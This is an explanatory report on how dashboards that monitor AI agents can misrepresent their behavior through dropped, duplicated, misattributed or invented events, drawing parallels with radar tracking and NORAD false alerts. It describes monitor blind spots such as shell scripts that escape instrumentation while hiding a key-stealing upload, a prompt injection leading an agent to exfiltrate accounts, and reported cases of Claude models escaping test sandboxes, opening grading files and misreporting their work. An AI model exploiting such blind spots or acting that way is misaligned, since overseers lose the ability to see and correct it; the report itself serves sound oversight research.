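# How Monitoring Dashboards for AI Agents Can Give a False Picture of Agent Behavior

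## How an agent's actions reach an overseer's screen

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model works toward a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files, running code and sending messages. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, defines an agent as a model that has access to tools in an environment and can act with them. An overseer is a person who watches agents at work and can step in. Overseers rarely see the agents act directly and instead look at a dashboard, a screen of timelines, charts, summaries and alerts that other software builds from records of the agents' actions. That software makes mistakes, such as dropping an action, showing it twice, crediting it to a different agent or adding one that never took place. The overseer may then mistake these errors for the agents' behavior.

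No single research field covers this problem. Some evidence comes from measurements of AI agent systems. Much of the rest comes from radar, sensor tracking and studies of people who work with displays, where similar errors have a longer history. Applying that evidence to agents is an inference.

### Why nobody reads everything

Language models produce text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Evaluation runs now reach millions and sometimes billions of tokens, according to Pilditch and colleagues. In the run they examine most closely, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The main agent, or orchestrator, made about 554 tool calls (requests to another program to do something). It launched sub-agents 79 times to do parts of the task. The sub-agents accounted for 89% of the run's almost 13 million tokens,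 so someone who read only the orchestrator's output would see about a ninth of the text.

An overseer can't realistically read the rest. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. Using the rough rule of thumb that a token is about three-quarters of a word, 13 million tokens would take about 680 hours to read, or 17 working weeks. It would probably take longer, since a lot of agent output is code and raw tool results.

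Anthropic's account of its 2026 computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes a larger run, in which dozens of agents produced about six billion output tokens in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. By the same arithmetic, reading this output would take one person roughly 150 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all to trust the proof, because a proof-checking program verified every step, but most agent tasks have no such checker.

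*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents generate intermediate actions faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that the relevant details sit in components that can change or disappear. A single choice can also matter more than thousands of routine steps. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from a dataset and so changes which population the analysis describes. Dropping them may be reasonable, but the user would want to know, and the evidence is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files.

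People can still miss mistakes when a display lists every step, with summaries in between. In the first of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants using this kind of display missed small but consequential errors.

So organizations put more software between the agent and the overseer. In August 2026, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published a practitioners' account of agents that run hundreds of sessions a day. An automated analysis flags sessions with loops, high costs or tool errors, and people review the flags. They may never read the sessions it doesn't flag.

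### Five steps from action to screen

An event is one thing an agent did or received, such as a tool call, a message or a file change. A monitoring system typically records events, joins them into runs, summarizes the runs, labels them and displays the result. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, divides much the same work into logging, structuring and mining. Real systems skip steps or change their order. For instance, a labeling program may read the raw record instead of a summary.

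Instrumentation is the code that records an agent's actions. It can sit inside the agent's software or at an outer boundary such as the operating system. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a simple version of the inside kind, a package that wraps each selected function of the agent in a second function. When the agent calls the original function, the wrapper writes a "start" record with the function's name, the time and a short summary of the inputs before the original runs. If the function succeeds, the wrapper writes a "complete" record with the duration and a summary of the result. If it fails, the wrapper writes an "error" record. One action therefore leaves two records, and the inputs and results have already been shortened at this first step. Instrumentation at the boundary can catch actions that the inside code does not cover. However, Wang and colleagues note that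 boundary records usually carry less information about the agent behind the action, so the actions have to be matched to agents afterwards.

Joining combines separate records into the history of a run. Most of the terms come from ordinary software monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Traces*, a page from an open standard for such monitoring, describes a span as the record of one operation. Each span has a start time, an end time and, unless it is the first, a parent, which is the larger operation it belongs to. Spans from the same run carry the same trace ID and together form a trace. In the page's example, the first span, named "hello", has no parent, and two other spans have the ID of "hello" in their parent field. A program can arrange the spans into a tree using only those fields.

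For agents, the tree shows who delegated what to whom. The teams in the CNCF account nest each sub-agent's spans under the trace of the agent that started it. Common names for these records are still being developed. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* proposes operation names such as "invoke_agent" and "execute_tool" and a field for the agent's identity, but the document still has the status "Development", and the identity field is mandatory only where it applies.

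A long trace is still too much to read, so a program, often a language model, shortens it. DiLLS, a system described by Wang and colleagues, summarizes the work of several agents at three levels, from the overall plan down to single operations. Another system, Watson, uses an agent's visible inputs and outputs to reconstruct reasoning that the agent never wrote out. This can help with debugging, but it also shows the overseer text that has no counterpart in the original record.

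Labeling sorts the record of an agent's behavior into categories or gives it scores. A language model that does this is called a judge. Transect, the software that Pilditch and colleagues built for reading long runs, separates facts already in the record, such as the number of tokens or the time of a human message, from a judge's opinions about what the agent was doing. The distinction is easy to lose once both appear on one chart. Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents, for example, come from the orchestrator's instructions, which may differ from what the sub-agents then did. The paper states this plainly, but an overseer who had not read it could easily take the label "reviewer" as evidence that a review took place.

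The last step is display, where someone decides which events get a mark on the timeline, which appear only as part of an average, and which set off an alert. The horizontal axis in Transect counts the agent's outputs, so equal distances on it can represent very different lengths of time.

### An invented run

In this invented example, a company wants its payroll totaled and a short status note posted to a public web page. An orchestrator assigns the payroll to sub-agent A and the note to sub-agent B. Both sub-agents are active throughout the run.

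| No. | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Starts A and tells it to total the payroll |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Starts B and tells it to post a status note, then clean up |
| 3 | A | Reads the payroll file |
| 4 | A | Writes the totals to a new file |
| 5 | B | Sends the status note to the public page; the attempt times out |
| 6 | B's software | Retries automatically with the same note; the page publishes it |
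| 7 | B | Runs a script that deletes temporary files |

The run involves no misbehavior. B never opens the payroll file, and its note contains no payroll data. The first attempt to post the note never reaches the page, so the note appears there once. The script deletes only temporary files.

### Four kinds of artifact

An artifact is a feature of the display that does not match what the agent did and that was produced by recording, processing or display. Radiologists use the word in this sense when they call a streak on a scan an artifact, whereas software engineers also use it for any file a program produces. Identifying an artifact requires the ground truth, which is what the agent actually did, established independently of the display being tested. The table gives the ground truth for the invented run, but for a real run someone has to establish it.

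Artifacts come in four kinds, and the payroll run can produce all of them:

- The display shows an event that never happened. A summarizing model adds that A compared its totals with last month's, a step no agent took. The run now looks more careful than it was.
- An event is missing. The service that stores the traces is unreachable while B runs its script, and event 7 never arrives. The CNCF account accepts this risk on purpose: agents should not have to wait for the tracing service, so during an outage the operator loses records while the agents carry on.
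- An event appears under the wrong agent. The display lists event 3, the payroll read, under B. Now B seems to have opened a file of salaries and then posted something to a public page.
- A real event appears with the wrong content, time or frequency. A counter adds events 5 and 6 together and shows two published notes where there is one.

Wrong times can have ordinary causes. In the worked example on the OpenTelemetry page, one of the child spans ends four hours after its parent, which lasted less than a millisecond. This is presumably a typo in the documentation, but a timeline drawn from those numbers would show a greeting lasting four hours.

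The kinds overlap a little. An event listed under the wrong agent is also missing from the right one, and to someone who looks only at B's page, the payroll read is an event that never happened. It makes sense to classify by the fault that needs fixing, which here is the link between event and agent.

A false statement by an agent is different from an error in the dashboard. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures. Suppose agent A writes "I checked the totals twice" but did not check them. If the dashboard shows this as a message from A, the display is accurate, because A did send that message, and the fault is A's. But if the software reads the message and puts a green tick beside "totals checked", the display presents A's claim as an observed event, and the tick is an artifact. An agent that deliberately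 tampers with its own records poses a separate security problem, which requires different defenses from unintended error.

### What a false picture costs

Pilditch and colleagues use the term "observability envelope" for the range of attributes that an evaluator can reliably see or infer from an evaluation. Its size depends on the transcript, the set-up of the AI system, the methods of analysis and the people who interpret the results. They argue that the envelope is narrowing because runs are getting longer and more frequent, while reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion. They wrote for evaluators, who mostly study finished runs, but the idea also applies to people who watch agents live and have less time to check.

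An overseer can plan around a known gap. If they know that the instrumentation does not cover scripts, they can check the disk after event 7. Artifacts are worse because they seem to fall within the instrumentation's coverage, so nobody has a reason to look further. Pilditch and colleagues see this danger in their own work, where judges could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims."

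A false picture can let real misbehavior go unnoticed. A well-documented case from 2026 involved a search through old records, not a live dashboard. After OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the review missed a separate batch of transcripts, which held evidence that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system in January 2026. A much wider scan, described in Anthropic's later assessment of the incidents, used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and found all four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

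The other risk is that an overseer acts against misbehavior that did not occur. An overseer who sees the payroll read listed under B might shut B down, take the note off the page, tell the staff that their salaries had leaked and perhaps have the model retrained to stop something it never did. No public case documents this error in agent monitoring as clearly as the Anthropic incidents document the first, so for now it is an inference from how the systems work. The lack of cases is weak evidence that the error is rare, because a person who stops an agent on a false alarm sees the alarm end and has little reason to check whether it was false.

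One artifact can cause both problems. When event 3 appears under B, B looks guilty and A's record shows no contact with the payroll file. If salary data leaked from A a week later, an overseer who searched for agents with access to that file would find B and miss A.

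## What agent logs omit, duplicate or mislabel

A monitoring system can use only the events that its instrumentation recorded, and any mistakes in those records carry over into its summaries, labels and plots. Which events the instrumentation misses depends mostly on where it is placed.

### Recording inside the agent's software

Instrumentation inside the agent's software has direct access to the context of an action, such as which agent was running, what instruction it had received and what the model wrote just before it acted. AgentTrace, the wrapper package described earlier, also replaces functions in common web-request and database libraries with versions that write a record. If the model's reply contains a marked passage of reasoning, AgentTrace stores that passage as a separate record.

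This coverage includes only the wrapped code. When an agent runs a shell script, the operating system starts a new process (a separate running program), where the replaced library functions normally don't exist. The log then has one record for the command and none for the files the script opened or the computers it contacted. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command can escape this kind of instrumentation. This is a large gap because coding agents run shell commands all the time.

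*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that checks before deployment should rest on the trajectory, the recorded sequence of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Any agent can produce one, even if the company behind the model keeps the model closed, and many failures are visible only there. This seems right for failures of reasoning. An agent that misreads its instructions and then works flawlessly on the wrong task may cause no unusual operating system activity. The argument is much less convincing for the effects of scripts, which may never appear in the trajectory.

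### Recording at the system boundary

AgentSight, built by Zheng and colleagues, records an agent's activity from the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run safely inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set of these programs reads the text exchanged between the agent and its language model while the encryption library holds it unencrypted. Another set records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps only data from the agent's process and its descendants.

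AgentSight then infers which model response led to which action. It traces each process back through the processes that started it. It links an action to a response if the action follows within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. It also looks for filenames, web addresses and commands from the response in the system calls that follow, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Finally, a second language model reads the linked record and writes an assessment.

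All of these clues can be misleading. Two sub-agents that run inside one program share the same process history, so it can't distinguish them. A slow action falls outside the time window, and an unrelated action on a busy machine can fall inside it. Unless the record also includes an agent identifier, the link is a guess, though often a good one.

Zheng and colleagues write that the combined clues "definitively" establish causes, but they did not measure how often the links are correct. Their three case studies show the kinds of problems that boundary recording can catch. In one, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send a file of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model flagged the attack. In another, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six coding agents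 held each other up by locking files, and 3,153 events remained even after merging. In a speed test, recording slowed the agents by 2.9% on average across three tasks, each run three times with and without AgentSight.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) also records from outside the agent, but analyzes the recordings without language models. It runs an agent in a small virtual machine and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. It then reduces each run to counts of the commands run, files opened and hosts (other computers) contacted. In one task, an agent had to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. One action in the agent's own log ran code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. AgentSpy recorded 35 connections for that action.

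To test AgentSpy, Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models. Two of the authors then read AgentSpy's reports on the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the task's own tests. In 16 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as contacting a service the task didn't call for. In six, the agent had opened the files used to grade it. In 15 (17%), it had reached the right result without some or all of the guidance that came with the task.

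These figures don't measure how much agent logs omit. They come from a comparison with tests of the final result, which can't detect an agent looking at the answers. Some of that activity may have been visible in the agents' own logs.

A second experiment tested this more directly by hiding harmful actions inside scripts. Bühler and colleagues planted five kinds of attack and ran each task five times with an instruction to run the script and five times without it. The agent carried out the planted behavior in 18 of the 25 runs that had the instruction. AgentSpy detected 14 of the 18 and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same attack, a script that added an attacker's address to the settings of a code repository. The change stayed inside the agent's permitted folder and used no network, so no rule matched it. The operating system was the right place to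 monitor, but detection also requires a rule that recognizes the event.

Boundary records can also be hard to interpret. When the two readers could not tell what an agent was trying to do, they went back to the agent's own log. In the bibliography task, they found there that the agent had searched for titles, although under its guidance it should have checked each entry's permanent identifier. A count of connections to Crossref would look much the same for both methods.

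### What the survey of 90 studies found

Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 studies, 16 of which are mainly about logging. The first three findings come from comparing those 16.

Most logging systems record individual calls to models and tools and tie them to a run. They record interactions between agents, or between an agent and another component, less consistently. A record of an interaction needs to show which agents or components took part and how they were related, as well as what happened at each end.

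Logs usually include inputs, outputs and timings, but fewer include the agent's reasons or its permissions. An overseer with a complete list of an agent's commands may therefore be unable to tell whether anyone had authorized them. If the reasons are missing, software that reads the logs later can only infer them.

Most systems record from inside the agent's software, and a smaller group records at a boundary. Each method captures information the other misses, but very few systems combine them. Wang and colleagues cite two that do.

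The survey compares what logging systems are designed to capture but does not measure how often they capture it correctly. Error rates for agent logs seem to be missing from the literature generally. The mechanisms of the errors below are known, but how often most of them occur is not.

### Errors in individual records

**Unlogged helper scripts.** Bühler and colleagues give an example in which someone has tampered with the guidance for the bibliography task so that the agent runs a script called "sync_cache.sh" before it reports. The script uploads the user's private keys, which can unlock other computers, and then performs the check that the task expects. The agent's log shows one tool call with exit code 0, which conventionally means success. The system calls show a program opening a private key and connecting to an outside server.

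The exit code in this example is accurate, but it applies only to the script's last step, the expected check, and not to the upload before it. An overseer who reads the log would see a routine cache refresh.

Software often shortens long results, either before the agent receives them or when logging them. In the bibliography run, the agent's first command printed so much text that the agent received a truncated version, noticed this and asked for a shorter list. The log accurately records what the agent saw, but an overseer would be wrong to assume that the agent had read the whole file. When a logger stores only a summary, as AgentTrace does, the agent may have seen the full result while the overseer sees only part of it, so a sensible next step can look unmotivated. Unless the record marks where the cut happened, an overseer can't tell these cases apart.

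**Retries logged as separate actions.** Much software repeats a failed request automatically, without the model deciding anything. If every attempt gets its own record, one decision looks like several. A network monitor can inflate the count further. Its chart of outside connections would show 35 for the bibliography agent's seven lookups, so the agent might appear to be flooding a public service with requests. But merging all repeats would hide cases like Zheng and colleagues' search example, where the agent chose to make the same failing call again and again. The record needs to show whether the model or the software around it started each attempt.

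**Clock differences can reverse the order of events.** Each machine stamps its records with its own clock, and the clocks never agree perfectly, so programs that sort records by time can put an effect before its cause. This is a familiar problem in systems spread over several computers, including those that run agents.

Suppose the orchestrator and sub-agent B in the payroll run are on different machines, and B's clock is 40 seconds slow. The orchestrator tells B to post the status note (event 2) at 10:00:10. B posts it (event 5) at 10:00:25, but its machine records 9:59:45. On a timeline sorted by these timestamps, B appears to publish to a public web page 25 seconds before the orchestrator tells it to. An overseer could reasonably take this for an unauthorized post. The record of which agent started which would show that this order is impossible, since B can't act before the orchestrator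 starts it, but only if a program checks for this.

**Requested actions logged as completed.** A "complete" record in AgentTrace means only that the function finished without raising an error. A function that queues a message finishes before the message is delivered, and one that handles a timeout internally and returns "timed out" also finishes normally. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light similarly led operators to believe a valve had closed when it had only been signaled to close.

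This could produce the doubled status note in the payroll run. If the posting tool handles the timeout of event 5 itself, the log marks that attempt as complete. The automatic retry, event 6, then adds a second completed post. If the retry had failed in the same way, the log would still show two completed posts, but the public page would have none.

### When the system keeps only some of the runs

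Accurate records can still give a false picture if the system keeps only some of them. Storing every run is expensive, so many monitoring systems use tail sampling, which means they wait until a run ends, then keep it if something went wrong and keep only a random sample of the rest. This makes sense for debugging, where failures matter most.

Suppose agents complete 10,000 runs and 200 fail. The system stores all 200 failures and 5% of the 9,800 successes, which is 490 runs. The store now holds 690 runs, and 200 of them are failures:

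| | All runs | Stored runs | Stored runs, each success counted 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Successes | 9,800 | 490 | 9,800 |
| Share that failed | 2% | 29% | 2% |

A dashboard that divides the 200 failures by the 690 stored runs shows a failure rate of 29%, more than 14 times the true rate. Weighting each run by one divided by its chance of being stored corrects this. Every failure was stored, so each has a weight of one, while each success had a 5% chance of being stored and has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. The 490 stored successes then count as 9,800 runs, and the failure rate is 200 ÷ (200 + 9,800) = 2%.

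The correction works only if the system stores the sampling rate along with the runs. Rates change, usually to save money. If an engineer lowers the rate for successes from 5% to 1%, the system keeps only 98 successful runs, and the uncorrected failure rate on the chart jumps from 29% to 67% even though the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

Weighting also can't recover runs that the sample left out. When a run ends, the system decides whether it failed, usually by checking for crashes and error messages, so misbehavior that causes neither is sampled at the lower rate used for successes. Suppose that an agent quietly copied private data in 20 of the 9,800 apparent successes. The system keeps each of these runs with a 5% chance, so on average it stores one of the 20, and the chance that it stores none is about 36% (0.95^20).

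### Simulated events recorded as real

A record can be accurate in every other detail and still mislabel whether the event was real. On November 9, 1979, the computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely reported a mass attack. Someone had inadvertently fed "test scenario data" into the live warning computers, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by US senators Hart and Goldwater, also attributes the alert to simulated data. It lists the alert among four that led officials to convene a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior military leaders.

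The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes test software whose simulated attack somehow crossed into the regular warning display. The popular story that a technician loaded the wrong training tape is probably too simple. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The false attack appeared at the same moment on screens at two other command posts. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without him on board. According to a memoir that the collection quotes, the national security adviser was a minute from calling President Carter when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

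Good simulated data looks like real data, so its content gave operators little reason to doubt it. Comparing the screens didn't help, because they all drew on the same contaminated source. Data straight from the sensors could serve as a check because it bypassed that source.

NORAD responded by moving its testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million. Two false alerts in June 1980 exposed a related weakness. NORAD constantly checked its lines to other command posts by sending a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Hart and Goldwater report that NORAD afterwards gave the line check its own format, with no field for missiles.

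Agent logs probably have the same problem, though this is an inference. Developers constantly test agents with invented customers, fake payments and planted secrets. If test and live runs go to the same store and only a "test" field distinguishes them, one missing value is enough to make a simulated theft look real.

### Real events taken for simulated ones

The opposite happened in the Anthropic incidents of 2026, described earlier. The Claude models' prompts described the test environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew this until the July review, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

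Reviewers found the attacks in the transcripts. Anthropic concedes that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped surface the problem sooner. Neither published account describes what any dashboard displayed during the runs or whether anyone was watching one. The incidents therefore show that the people responsible for the test environment held a false belief about it while stored records contained evidence against that belief for months, but they do not show that a dashboard displayed a false label.

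In the run where Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, there was plenty of evidence that the system was real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the tool outputs from that run, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

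The wrong label also misled the model's overseers. In July, Anthropic stated that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the model's stated beliefs. It also tested new monitors on the old transcripts. Those that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. They caught the other incidents, and separate monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behavior reliably.

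The July review missed the fourth incident for a similar reason. It covered only runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The company discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI systems. For its wider scan, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for traces of internet access, such as public network addresses, instead of relying on its own list of connected tests.

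Boundary recording could apply the same idea while a test is running. One AgentSpy rule raises an alert when an agent connects to a host that isn't on the task's approved list. In a test meant to have no internet access, that list would be nearly empty, and the first outside connection would trigger the alert, however the prompt described the environment. Nobody has reported trying this on the tests in question, but it would let testers measure whether the agent had internet access instead of assuming it didn't.

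## Attaching events to the right agent

An accurate record can still be filed under the wrong agent. Radar engineers call the general problem data association, which means deciding which detection belongs to which object. They can't avoid it, because a radar echo gives a position but no name. They have studied how association fails for about fifty years, and much of what they learned seems to apply to agents. However, software can write an agent's identity on every record.

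### How a tracker works

A tracker is a program that turns detections, such as the echoes from each sweep of a radar, into tracks. A track is the program's running estimate of one object's identity, position and motion. Some detections, known as clutter, come from waves, birds or electrical noise and belong to no object of interest. After each sweep the tracker goes through the same cycle:

1. It predicts where each tracked object should be now from its last estimated position and speed.
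2. It draws a boundary, called a gate, around each prediction and rejects detections outside it.
3. It assigns the remaining detections to tracks.
4. It updates each track by moving the estimate from the prediction toward the assigned detection. The noisier the sensor, the smaller the move.
5. It starts tentative tracks from leftover detections and confirms those that keep getting more. It deletes tracks that have gone too long without one.

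The gate test computes a single number for each pair of track and detection:

d² = (z − ẑ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − ẑ)

Here z is the detection, written as a column of numbers such as meters east and meters north, and ẑ is the tracker's prediction of it. The difference z − ẑ is the miss, and the ᵀ turns that column into a row so that the product is one number. S is the covariance matrix of the miss, which describes how large misses usually are in each direction when the detection belongs to the track. It combines the uncertainty of the prediction with the noise of the sensor. Multiplying by S⁻¹, the inverse of S, gives less weight to misses in directions where the prediction is uncertain. So d² is a squared distance measured in units of expected error.

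Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 meters east to west and 20 meters north to south, and are independent. A detection 40 meters north of the prediction has d² = (40/20)² = 4, while one 40 meters east has d² = (40/10)² = 16. The usual threshold for two dimensions is 9.21, so the tracker keeps the northern detection and rejects the eastern one.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that a track's own detection has a d² above a threshold g is e^(−g/2). For g = 9.21 that chance is 1%, so the gate lets in 99% of the correct detections. A threshold of 13.82 lets in 99.9%, but it also lets in more clutter and more detections from neighboring objects.

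Tracks can fail in five main ways:

- A false track follows no real object, usually because some clutter happened to line up.
- A missed track is a real object that the tracker doesn't show.
- A broken track is one object's history split between two or more tracks.
- Swapped tracks have exchanged the objects they follow, so that each carries the other's identity or history.
- Merged tracks have drawn together until an operator can't tell them apart, or have become one track for two objects.

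Swaps are probably the hardest to notice, because every object still has exactly one track and the track is in the right place.

### Why close tracks merge or push apart

When two objects are close together, each detection falls inside both objects' gates. The tracker then has to average over the possible assignments or choose one, and either approach distorts the resulting tracks.

Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) calculates the probability of each possible assignment of detections to tracks, then averages the resulting positions, weighted by those probabilities. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) gives a minimal example with two objects on a line, one at +1 and one at −1. The sensor reports both positions perfectly, but each detection is equally likely to belong to either track. JPDA therefore places both tracks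 at ½ × (+1) + ½ × (−1) = 0, where there is no object.

JPDA is designed to minimize average squared error, and by that standard 0 is the right estimate, even though that position is certainly empty. An estimate of 0 is always off by 1, so its squared error is 1. An estimate of +1 is exactly right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its average squared error is 2.

Multiple hypothesis tracking (MHT) compares possible histories of assignments over several sweeps and keeps the most probable one, so its tracks repel each other instead of merging.

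To see why, take two objects on a line at distance d, and a sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 1. A simple committing tracker gives the higher reading to the upper object and the lower reading to the lower one. Sometimes noise makes the readings cross, and the tracker silently uncrosses them. The upper track thus always gets the higher number, even when that number came from the lower object. Kropfreiter and colleagues show that the average distance between the estimates is d + 2Δ, where

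Δ = (1/√π) e^(−d²/4) − d · Q(d/√2)

and Q(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable exceeds x. For d = 1, Δ is about 0.2, so the objects look 1.4 apart, or 40% too far. For d = 3 the excess is under 1%. Two objects in exactly the same place would look 1.13 apart. For the same reason, when objects cross, their MHT tracks tend to "bounce" off each other, and each then carries on with the other's identity.

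A newer method, belief propagation, passes probabilities back and forth between tracks and detections until they settle. The result approximates JPDA's probabilities but is overconfident, which helps. Kropfreiter and colleagues illustrate this by raising each probability to a power ρ and rescaling. Suppose the odds in the +1/−1 example are 60 to 40. With ρ = 1, which is JPDA, the track that probably belongs at +1 is placed at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. With ρ = 2, the odds become about 69 to 31 and the track is placed at 0.38. As ρ grows without limit, the track's position approaches +1, where MHT would put it. Belief propagation behaves as if ρ were somewhat above 1. It also usually stores each track as a set of possible positions, which can form two separate clusters, whereas JPDA summarizes the possibilities with a single bell curve.

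Kropfreiter and colleagues compared the methods in four simulated scenarios, each with 1,000 runs of 300 one-second steps. The conditions were hard because the sensor detected each object only half the time, with errors of about 10 meters, and each sweep added an average of ten false detections over a square 1.5 kilometers wide.

| Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|
| Two objects approach, move side by side 10 meters apart for 100 steps, then separate | MHT showed them too far apart. JPDA showed them too close, and its tracks stayed together for roughly 40 steps after the objects had parted |
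| Two objects start side by side and separate after 150 steps | JPDA started only one track for both while they were close. MHT and belief propagation started two |
| Two objects cross | MHT pushed the tracks apart near the crossing. JPDA's tracks were slow to separate after it |
| Six to nine objects meet near one point | With nine objects, JPDA's error stayed high long after they had separated. Belief propagation's error was lower. The comparison left out MHT |

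Belief propagation showed no repulsion and much less merging. Two modified versions of JPDA did about as well in the first and third scenarios, but in the second they also showed one track for two objects. With six objects, belief propagation was slower than JPDA, taking a median of 24 seconds per run against 1.4. With nine, it took 31 seconds on average, while JPDA took 49 minutes.

The ranking deserves some caution because several of the paper's authors helped to develop belief propagation tracking, and all the results come from simulations. The evidence for the two distortions is stronger, since other papers had already described merging in 1985 and repulsion in 2009, and both follow from the mathematics.

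### Scoring identity over time

Testing a tracker by comparing its picture with the truth at each moment and adding up the errors misses identity errors almost completely. *A metric on the space of finite sets of trajectories* (Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson, 2016) gives an example with one object observed at five moments. One tracker uses a single track throughout. Another, with equally accurate positions, uses one track for the first three moments and a new track for the last two. Their moment-by-moment scores are identical, although the second tracker has split the object's history between two tracks.

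Their metric scores whole trajectories instead. At each moment it matches every true object to a track or leaves it unmatched. In its simplest form, the total cost is

position errors + (c/2) × (missed + false) + γ × switches

where c is the largest distance that still counts as a match, "missed" and "false" count unmatched objects and tracks at each moment, and γ is the penalty for a switch. A switch occurs when an object's match changes from one track to another. The metric uses whichever set of matches gives the lowest total.

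In the broken example, the object is matched to tracks 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, which is one switch. If two objects exchange tracks halfway through four moments, their matches are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 1, 1, which is two switches. A change between matched and unmatched counts as half a switch, so the score stays the same when truth and estimate are swapped. Counted by track instead of by object, the broken example has one track losing its object and another gaining it, and the two halves add up to one switch.

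The result depends on γ. For example, *TGOSPA Metric Parameters Selection and Evaluation for Visual Multi-object Tracking* (2024) considers a track that briefly jumps to a neighboring object and then returns, which the metric can count as two switches or as none. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (2025) describes a later version that also allows different penalties for missed and false objects. This would suit an overseer who considers missing a real agent worse than reporting one that doesn't exist.

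Dashboard tests can also miss swapped labels. Suppose the dashboard swaps the labels of sub-agents A and B after event 3 of the payroll run. Every action still appears at the right time, and the display still shows two sub-agents, so a test that checks only those things would pass. But the display now shows A reading the payroll file and then posting to a public page. A trajectory metric would detect the swap and count it as two switches.

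### The same failures in agent records

An agent has no position on a map, so the comparison with tracking is an inference. The counterpart of a detection is a record, and the counterpart of a track is the history that a dashboard shows under one agent's name. With those substitutions, each tracking failure has an ordinary cause in software:

| Failure | A possible cause in agent records | What the overseer sees |
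|---|---|---|
| Merged | Several agents share a session identifier or a name | One agent that did everything |
| Broken | An agent gets a new session identifier after a restart | Two short, unrelated runs |
| False | A sub-agent's record loses the link to its parent | An extra agent that nobody seems to have started |
| Missed | A search covers only top-level agents | No trace of the sub-agent |
| Swapped | The software attaches each agent's records to the other | Two plausible histories, both wrong |

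**Shared and reused session identifiers.** A session is usually one conversation or one run of an agent program, and its identifier is a convenient way to group records. Suppose the payroll company's software gives the orchestrator and both sub-agents the same session identifier, and the dashboard shows one agent per session. After the two start-up events, the overseer would see this history under a single name:

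- reads the payroll file
- writes totals to a new file
- sends a note to a public page
- sends the note again
- runs a script that deletes files

The dashboard appears to show one agent copying salary data, publishing it and destroying the evidence. Every recorded event happened, but three agents were responsible for them, and the dashboard lists them all under one agent's name.

Existing tools record enough for a dashboard to attach events to the right agent. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, explains that a sub-agent's spans nest under the tool call that started it. Spans also carry a session identifier by default, and filtering on it shows several calls in the same session as one timeline. This helps with following a conversation, but a dashboard that flattens the timeline into one list of actions loses the nesting that distinguishes the agents.

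A different error occurs when a system reuses a finished agent's identifier for a new agent and the old agent's history is attributed to the new one. Radar systems have had this problem too, including with track numbers when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Normally only the first span of a run has no parent, so a sub-agent whose parent link is missing looks exactly like an independent agent. If a conversation used five sub-agents and all five links were missing, it would appear as six unrelated conversations, and an overseer might wonder who had launched the other five.

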